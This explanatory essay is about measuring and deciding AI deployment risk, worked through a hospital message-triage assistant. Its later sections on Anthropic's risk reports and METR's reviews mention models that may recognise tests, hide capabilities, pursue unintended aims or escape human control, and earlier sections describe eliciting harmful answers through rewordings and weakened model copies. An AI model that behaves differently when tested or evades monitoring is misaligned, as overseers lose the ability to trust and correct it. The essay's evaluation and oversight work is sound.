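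*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The hospital's test has a similar weakness because it includes only messages that nurses recognised as urgent. If the nurses mistook some heart attacks for indigestion, the test omits those messages. The rule also treats every message as a separate trial. If someone wrote the 3,000 messages by rewording 30 cases, finding no failures would provide little evidence about a 31st case.

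### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aircraft makers have much stricter targets than 1 in 10,000. A common requirement for critical equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, so the target is not too strict.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how likely software is to keep working after a failure-free test, if nothing else is known about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To establish an even chance of lasting a billion hours, engineers would have to test the software without a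 failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rare and slow to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers cannot assume that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one. An AI vendor's updates raise the same problem, and the vendor would probably change the model several times in the 30 months it would take the hospital group to collect its 30,000 messages.

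A vendor's good record adds only a little confidence that its next product will be reliable. If all n of its earlier products met a target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For eight successful products, that is 90%, which is far too low for a system that must almost never fail.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt was now about whether the test setup was correct, including the part that decides whether each result counts as a failure. This applies strongly to language models, because testers often use a second model to mark the first one's answers. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a fixed limit on what testing can prove, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed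 to them. How much a test can prove depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

### What driverless-car mileage shows

Driverless cars are the best-known case of this problem. The usual benchmark is the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least that safe. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, but 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 225 years of test driving, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

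Companies released them anyway, and the miles have since accumulated. By September 2026, Waymo had reported 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The company puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a gap far too large to be luck. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar result. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

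There is much less evidence on deaths. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a count of zero would fall just short of the rule of three's standard, and we could conclude very little from one or two deaths.

These comparisons also depend on matching the cars with human drivers on similar roads and counting the same kinds of crash. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Crash totals combine different versions of the software and leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as when a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut.

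### Rare failures at large scale

A test may use a few thousand queries, but people send popular language models billions of queries a day. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each query, it will happen once a day on average in a service that handles a million queries a day. The chance of at least one such failure on any given day is 63%, but a test of 1,000 queries would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it.

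With 100,000 messages a month, the hospital group would see this failure about once every ten months and would probably take it for an isolated mistake. A vendor with 200 customers of the same size would have 20 cases a month. If the customers reported their cases, the vendor could recognise a pattern that none of them could see alone.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a test that finds no failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a different answer each time. The researchers estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording a single pass or fail. The hospital's safety team could do something similar by sending the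 assistant the same urgent message 100 times. If the assistant marks it as routine three times, the message's elicitation probability is about 3%, although a single run would probably have missed the problem.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test did. The researchers found that the highest values rise in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the value that only one query in n exceeds, then approximately

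−log Q(n) = C/nᵏ

They worked out the constants C and k from the ten highest values in the test, then used the formula for a much larger n.

Counting zeros makes the extrapolation easier to follow. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a bad answer (eight zeros), and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance (six zeros). The number of zeros has fallen by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have 4.5 zeros, or a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 3.4 zeros, or 1 in 2,400. This forecast can be made even if none of the test queries produced a bad answer.

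The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried this on the company's Claude models. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and checked the forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

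A factor of ten is still a wide margin. In the invented example, a forecast of 1 in 2,400 would count as a success if the truth were anywhere between 1 in 240 and 1 in 24,000. That is precise enough to show that a failure is likely within a year, but not to choose between two similar vendors. In most experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. They tested forecasts for at most hundreds of thousands of queries, so forecasts for billions would require extending the same curve much further.

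The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution may shift as attackers adapt to a model or people start using it in new settings. If patients begin dictating their messages, for example, a forecast based on typed messages could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast with recent queries while a system is in use.

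### Sampling from a less safe copy

If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, estimating that chance by brute force takes tens of thousands of answers to the query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduced the number needed by using importance sampling, a statistical method for studying rare events (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more readily, collected answers from the copy, and corrected for the alteration.

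The correction gives each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy answers a query 500 times and 250 of the answers are harmful. If each of those is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.05 harmful answers out of 500, so the original would answer harmfully about once in 10,000 tries. In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force to give about the same estimates.

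They also showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model trained to refuse such requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they collected 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, a difference between the models that the single-answer test did not detect.

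The 74% is the share of requests, not answers, and many of those requests may have produced only one or two harmful answers in 10,000. That rate is alarming if an attacker can keep trying, but less so if each person asks once.

Wording made a large difference too. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from less than one in a million to almost one in five with the worst wording. They could still forecast the worst cases fairly well by estimating the risk for many wordings and applying the kind of statistics that Jones and colleagues used. But they made and tested their forecasts on rewordings of the same 309 requests, which is easier than forecasting what strangers will write.

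The hospital group could not use importance sampling on its vendor's model, because that requires access to the model's internal workings, but it could ask the vendor to run the method. The researchers also relied on an AI judge to decide which answers were harmful, so any errors the judge made would affect the estimate.

### From failures to harm

Both methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. Touzet and colleagues point out that tests of a model are only one input to a risk estimate, which also has to include what happens after the model fails. Engineers use two kinds of diagram for this.

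An event tree starts with a failure and traces its possible outcomes, with a probability at each branch. The hospital group could draw one for the original assistant, which misses 2% of urgent messages, and calculate the results for a year, although the last two shares are guesses.

| Step | Share | Patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient sends an urgent message | | 12,000 |
| Assistant marks it as routine | 2% | 240 |
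| Nurses do not find it in time | 25% | 60 |
| Patient suffers lasting injury or dies | 10% | 6 |
| Patient dies | 1 in 6 of those harmed | 1 |

The tree also helps the group describe severity. Of the 60 patients who wait too long, 54 recover fully, five have lasting injuries and one dies. It is better to record all three outcomes, because an entry that gave only the typical one would leave out the death.

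Severity also depends on whether failures happen close together. A faulty update that sent every urgent message to the routine queue for a week would misplace about 230 of them, almost as many as ordinary errors do in a year. The nurses would be unlikely to find three-quarters of the 230 in time, because the messages would all come in the same week. The update would therefore probably hurt more people than a year of ordinary errors.

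A fault tree works in the other direction, from the harm back to its causes. The group might start with "nobody reads an urgent message in time" and ask what could cause it. Either the assistant marks the message as routine and the nurses overlook it, or the network fails and nobody notices. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two events when both must happen, and adds them when either is enough. Adding is accurate as long as both events are rare.

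### Lessons from the first nuclear risk study

Probabilistic risk assessment combines these trees with data on failure rates. Its first large trial was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. No reactor of the kind under study had ever melted down, so the commission could not estimate the probability of a meltdown from past cases. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, proposed calculating it from the failure rates of components. One of the commission's advisers was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt it, according to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

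Rasmussen's team spent three years and $3 million on the study and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the figure, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, asked outside scientists to review the study. The reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". They also objected that the summary used "soothing tones" and ignored the uncertainty, as the agency's historian recounts in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary.

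The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had identified small leaks of coolant and operators' mistakes as important routes to a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The NRC gradually returned to the method and used it more to find weak points in reactors than to prove them safe.

The study was much less successful with hazards its team had set aside. It treated the risk from tsunamis as negligible because regulators required coastal plants to withstand the largest expected waves. The study covered only US plants, but the same reasoning failed in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami rose above the Fukushima Daiichi plant's defences and flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

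### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method cannot be applied directly to AI. As with FMEA, the problem is that a neural network has no separate parts whose failure rates engineers could combine, as they do for the generators and breakers of a power grid. An AI model may also change with each release, and an advanced system may fail in ways that no one has diagrammed.

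The revised method differs from the original in three main ways. Assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, instead of from a list of components. They then trace how each of these could lead to harm in society, working both from causes to harms and from harms to causes. Finally, they place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, typically covering a factor of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind it. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

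The bands are a sensible response to poor data, but Wisakanto and colleagues offer no evidence that two teams would put the same risk in the same band. If one team chose "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000" and another chose "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000", someone reading only one team's report card could not tell that the teams disagreed.

The hospital group can use a simpler version that treats the assistant as a single part, with a failure rate from testing, and draws the trees for the people and software around it. The group should also calculate with a range instead of a single number. If the assistant missed 20 of 1,000 test messages, its true miss rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. Suppose the head nurse thinks the nurses overlook between 10% and 50% of the misplaced messages. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives between one and 15 patients a month who wait too long. The earlier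 estimate of five is in that range, but giving only one number made it look much more certain than it was.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree can give a badly wrong answer when two safeguards are not independent. Suppose each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000.

Suppose that two safeguards each fail in 1 in 100 cases, and that a tenth of each one's failures have a cause that disables both. The shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases, or 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent, and they coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of cases. Both safeguards therefore fail together in 0.001081 of cases, or about 1 in 900. That is about eleven times the rate of 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the two failure rates, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are independent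 of the other's.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. All three would still fail together about 1 time in 1,000. Halving the shared portion would help more, reducing joint failures of the original pair to about 1 in 1,700. For the hospital, this might mean paying for a telephone line that works when the network is down instead of another program that reads messages.

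Nuclear engineers had begun to model common-cause failures by 1975, according to BINUS's *History of Risk Assessment* (2020). Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk still tends to overlook such dependencies between failures.

Safeguards can also fail together because a case is hard for all of them, even if they share no other cause of failure. Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 urgent messages each month are hard to recognise, and two readers each miss ten of those and none of the others. Each reader misses 1% of all urgent messages, so if their misses were independent, both would miss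 the same message only once in 10,000. But all their misses fall among the same 100 hard messages. Even if each reader's ten misses are spread randomly among those 100, both will miss the same message once a month on average, or once in 1,000.

The 25% in the event tree therefore has to be estimated from messages that the assistant misplaced. Nurses might overlook only 2% of all urgent messages but a quarter of those that describe a heart attack as indigestion. The group can check this by giving both the assistant and a nurse the same 1,000 past emergencies. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should have less than one miss in common on average. If they have eight in common, the nurse missed 40% of the emergencies that the assistant missed, so she is a much weaker safeguard than the group would expect from her overall error rate of 2%.

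### Asking experts for numbers

Some of the numbers in a tree cannot come from tests. For example, the hospital group can't experiment to find out how many patients would suffer lasting harm if an emergency were left until morning. It has to ask people who know something about it. Organizations usually do this in a meeting, where the answer tends to be the most senior person's opinion.

Structured expert elicitation is a more careful way to ask experts for estimates. It starts with a question that has a definite answer, such as "Of 1,000 patients whose urgent message waits until the next day, how many will suffer lasting injury?" Several emergency doctors and nurses answer separately, each giving a best guess and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true number. They then explain their reasoning to one another and may revise their answers in private. Someone who did not give an estimate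 combines the answers and records the disagreements.

An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the truth. To measure this, the group can mix in questions whose answers it knows but the experts don't, such as how many urgent messages arrived last March. If an expert answers 20 of these, about 18 of the ranges should contain the right number. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident, and the group should give their other answers less weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used version of this scoring in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

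The record of expert estimates is mixed. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that its team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. Unstructured scores can be worse, as the English radiotherapy team's conflicting FMEA scores showed. Giving more weight to experts who do better on test questions seems to help. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional elicitations in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Weighted answers scored better overall than a plain average in 26 of the 33. They were more precise, though somewhat less well calibrated.

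For AI, the difficulty is finding suitable test questions. A doctor who makes good estimates about last March's messages knows the hospital well enough to help judge the harm from a delay. Those estimates are weak evidence that the doctor can also judge how likely next year's model is to ignore an instruction. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, but they list calibrated expert judgement at scale among the methods that still need development.

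### Whether weak numbers are better than none

Safety engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to put numbers on failures they cannot measure. Littlewood and Strigini describe colleagues who firmly oppose this for design faults because they see it as a waste of resources and a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an official standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from how a program was developed, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

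WASH-1400 supports this objection. It acknowledged that its data were poor, but the reassuring figure in its summary reached far more people than those doubts did. An organisation that wants to launch a product has a similar reason to prefer a low number, and it can choose favourable assumptions at many points in a long calculation.

Littlewood and Strigini still favour numbers. Critics want better engineering practices in place of probabilities, but to argue that one practice is better, they have to claim that it makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probability. Littlewood and Strigini also think a calculation is useful when it reveals how little anyone knows. A manager can call an assistant "thoroughly tested" without saying what the testing proved, but "at most 12 misses a year, with 95% confidence" can be checked and may turn out to be unacceptable. They also report that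 other people defended certifying aircraft software without proof of very low failure rates on the grounds that such proof was impossible. The risk was still there without the number, and regulators still had to decide whether the aircraft could fly.

The case for numbers is stronger, provided that each estimate is kept with its range and sources. The hospital group's board will use the risk register when it decides whether to approve the assistant. An entry of "five patients a month, plausibly one to 15; the assistant's error rate comes from 1,000 test messages, and the nurses' rate is the head nurse's guess" would be better than "five patients a month" alone. Readers can then see that the nurses' rate is less certain, with a range that spans a factor of five, compared with about two and a half for the assistant's error rate. The easiest way to improve the estimate is therefore to put 100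 invented emergencies in the routine queue and count how many the nurses find in time.

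## Deciding whether to deploy and who bears the remaining risk

The hospital group's board now has estimates with ranges and must use them to decide whether to deploy the system. Other industries use several rules for this kind of decision, and they can give different answers about the same system. As with its limit on risk, the board should choose its rule before it sees the figures.

### Fixed limits

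Some nuclear regulators set a maximum probability for serious accidents and make operators show that their reactors are below it. In the United States, the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The French limit for core damage is 1 in 100,000. A reactor with a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage, the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, would meet the American limit but not the French one.

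Outsiders can check a decision against a fixed limit, and they will notice if someone relaxes it. The risk estimate is easier to manipulate. A team whose first estimate is over the limit, at 1 in 8,000, may revise its assumptions until it gets an acceptable 1 in 11,000, while a team that gets 1 in 11,000 the first time has no reason to recheck its assumptions. Setting a limit for each system also lets the total risk grow as systems are added. If a hospital's board allows each AI system to delay one urgent patient a month, 12 systems could delay 12 patients a month.

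### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner killed by a fall of rock. The Court of Appeal ruled that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Safety engineers call this reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British nuclear operators must still justify their plants this way. Behrens and Özcan note that numerical limits matter less in Britain than in the United States or France, and that the regulator judges each plant individually.

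Suppose the hospital group could pay a nurse $90,000 a year to spend every afternoon rereading the routine messages of patients with heart or lung disease. She would find five emergencies a year misfiled as routine, and one in ten of those patients would otherwise have died or suffered lasting injury. She would prevent one such harm every two years, at a cost of $180,000. British government departments value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the group should employ her even if the assistant already meets the board's limit.

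A company can game this rule because it usually estimates both the cost and the benefit. The group could double the estimated cost by assuming that it would need agency staff, or lower the estimated benefit by assuming that the nurse would find only one emergency. A manager could also use the same calculation a year later to argue for dropping her. Britain's Health and Safety Executive restricts such arguments by combining ALARP with fixed limits. It normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it.

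### No worse than current practice

French railways require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. US regulators apply a similar test to many medical devices, which manufacturers can sell after showing they are as safe and effective as a device already on the market. The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers rests on the same idea. This approach suits AI because people only have to agree on how safe the work was before, not on an acceptable number of deaths.

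The easiest way to game the comparison is to choose a poor baseline. A medical device manufacturer can compare its device with one that reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so small losses of safety can accumulate. DePuy brought an all-metal hip implant to the US market this way in 2005, without a clinical trial, and recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Similarly, the hospital group could make almost any AI assistant look good by measuring its nurses' errors during a flu outbreak, when they are likely to make more of them.

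Some groups of people can also be worse off even when the average result improves. For example, the assistant might miss up to 5% of urgent messages in Polish and still do better than the nurses overall.

### Precaution when estimates are poor

Under a precautionary rule, the people who want to introduce something must show that it is safe. Behrens and Özcan give the example of Danish food authorities, who emphasise precaution for high-risk products. The rule makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

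Both supporters and opponents of a deployment can exploit a precautionary rule. An opponent can always name another unknown, and a supporter can insist that the estimates are good enough for the rule not to apply. People who apply the rule also tend to treat the existing arrangement as safe. For example, a hospital that rejects an AI assistant because of its unknown errors will still have the errors that nurses already make.

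### Whether the hospital should use the assistant

Suppose the group compares its nurses' past sorting with ambulance and admission records and finds that nurses working without the assistant miss 0.5% of urgent messages, or 60 a year. The new version of the assistant missed none of its 3,000 test messages, which gives an upper limit of 12 misses a year.

The figures for the assistant and the nurses do not cover the same messages, because the test of the assistant left out the urgent ones that nurses had failed to recognise. Taken at face value, the assistant just meets the board's limit of one patient a month, the nurses miss five times that many, and switching would spare at least 48 patients a year. But if the assistant also missed all the urgent messages left out of the test, it could miss as many as 72 patients a year. The group can easily settle this by running the assistant on the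 emergencies that the admission records revealed.

Live messages may also differ from the test messages. If a tenth of patients started dictating and the assistant missed 5% of their urgent messages, that would add 60 misses a year and cancel the whole advantage.

The upper limit also doesn't cover faults that future vendor updates might introduce. About 33 urgent messages arrive each day. If a third of them included a photo, and an update made the assistant treat every message with a photo as routine, it would misplace 11 urgent messages a day, or 77 in a week. An update that sent every urgent message to the routine queue would cancel out the expected saving of 48 patients in a day and a half.

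On this evidence, the board should not replace the nurses' reading with the assistant, but it could use the assistant to choose which messages they read first, provided they still read all of them the same day. It should also decide now what results would make it reconsider, such as the assistant missing no more than five of the next 3,000 urgent messages when checked against admission records. Nurses alone would miss about 15. Five misses would put the upper limit on the assistant's expected misses at about 11, so its advantage over the nurses would be unlikely to be luck.

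### Risk matrices

Many organisations make such decisions with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. Staff find each hazard's square and read off a rating. They typically accept a low risk, try to reduce a medium one, and stop the project for a high one. The hospital group might use this grid.

| Events a year | One patient delayed | 2 to 50 patients delayed | More than 50 patients delayed |
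|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 to 12 | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than 1 | Low | Low | Medium |

A board can read a risk matrix in a minute, and drawing one makes people discuss likelihood and severity separately. But each square covers a very wide range. The middle one includes everything from one event a year that delays two patients to 12 events that each delay 50, so "medium" can mean two delayed patients a year or 600.

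The grid can also rank two risks in the wrong order. It gives a low rating to a vendor fault that delays 50 patients once every two years, and a medium rating to a network failure that delays three patients twice a year. Yet the vendor fault delays 25 patients a year on average, while the network failure delays six. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that when more frequent events are less severe, as they often are, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

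Matrices are also easy to game. The 60 emergencies a year that nurses miss would count as medium. If someone split them among five causes, such as spelling mistakes and missing photos, with 12 misses each, the register would show five low risks and nobody would have to act. Changing the cutoffs between bands has the same effect. A matrix is useful for deciding which hazards to discuss first, but the board should base its approval on the estimates used to fill it in.

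### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After the Piper Alpha disaster, a public inquiry recommended that operators submit one for every British offshore platform. British nuclear operators must also produce safety cases and update them when they make significant changes to a plant. A safety case requires the operator to explain why anyone should believe the system is safe enough, which a fixed limit on its own does not.

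The group's case would start with a main claim: "If the assistant decides the reading order and nurses read every message the same day, no more than 12 urgent patients a year will wait too long." The team would then break this claim into smaller ones that it can support separately.

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misplaces at most 12 urgent messages a year | No misses among 3,000 past messages | Future messages resemble past ones |
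| Nurses find most misplaced messages the same day | They found 80 of 100 invented emergencies in the routine queue | They will be as careful in a busy week |
| No update goes live untested | A clause in the vendor's contract | The vendor will recognise a change that matters |

The last column is often the most useful because it shows where a reviewer should ask for stronger evidence. Here the contract is weak evidence, since a promise to announce updates does not prevent them. A technical control that keeps the old version running until the hospital approves the new one would be much stronger.

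The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and they look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked near a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. About 40% of the hazards in it were still open when the contractor handed it over. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

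The hospital group could make the same mistake if it had already announced a launch date, since pressure to meet a deadline can lead people to disregard a review. To guard against this, it can pay someone outside the project to write the opposing case, using the same data to argue that more than 12 patients a year will wait too long. Before testing begins, the team should also write down which results would make it withdraw the main claim. If nobody can think of any, the evidence doesn't support the claim.

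### How AI developers set their limits

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly do both themselves. Twelve of them have published safety frameworks, company policies for managing catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

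*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a risk management framework, proposed earlier by members of the same team, that combines methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. Its four parts are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

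Under this framework, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then converts that limit into pairs of thresholds, one for a sign of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. If the sign of danger reaches its threshold, the company must meet the safeguard threshold or pause. The company must also use a model of how the harm would happen to show why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk within the limit it set. The hospital group could set paired thresholds too. If the assistant misplaces more than two urgent messages in a month, nurses must read every routine message within four hours, and if they cannot, the group switches the assistant off.

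Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, which matters a great deal when harms are hard to forecast.

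Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors. This applies the "no worse than current practice" rule, but with a baseline the industry sets for itself. If each company may take as much risk as the least careful one, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and some of the scoring was subjective. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have done much better by adopting existing practices. California law may even encourage companies to be vague, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is hard to prove if the company promised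 only to do what is "appropriate".

In February 2026, Anthropic announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary, and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied in October that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic business, including strict safeguards against biological misuse.

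GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organisation, partly supports the company. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that nobody will follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The point about honesty is fair, but a developer that can rewrite its limit when it becomes inconvenient does not have a fixed limit in the nuclear regulators' sense.

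### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, which resemble safety cases. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument a developer can make in a safety case for advanced AI: that the model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

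Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three to assess misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Two of its numbered claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is severely misaligned. It also lists the argument's limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

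According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that one of its programs for screening chemical and biological requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Any earlier argument that relied on that program, even a careful one, was weaker than it looked.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods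 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

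A poor argument can lead to a correct conclusion, but it gives little help with the next decision. An argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities stops holding as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards and training to reach the same conclusion about much more capable models.

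The reviews are not fully independent either. Anthropic could have vetoed the October one, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That review was also fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. METR later had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's concern that the details could help other developers move faster is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the argument. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer, according to the company's record of policy changes.

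Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims partly meet this need, but nobody can say what observation would prove "somewhat likely" wrong. The hospital's claim of at most 12 delayed patients is testable because a 13th would prove it wrong.

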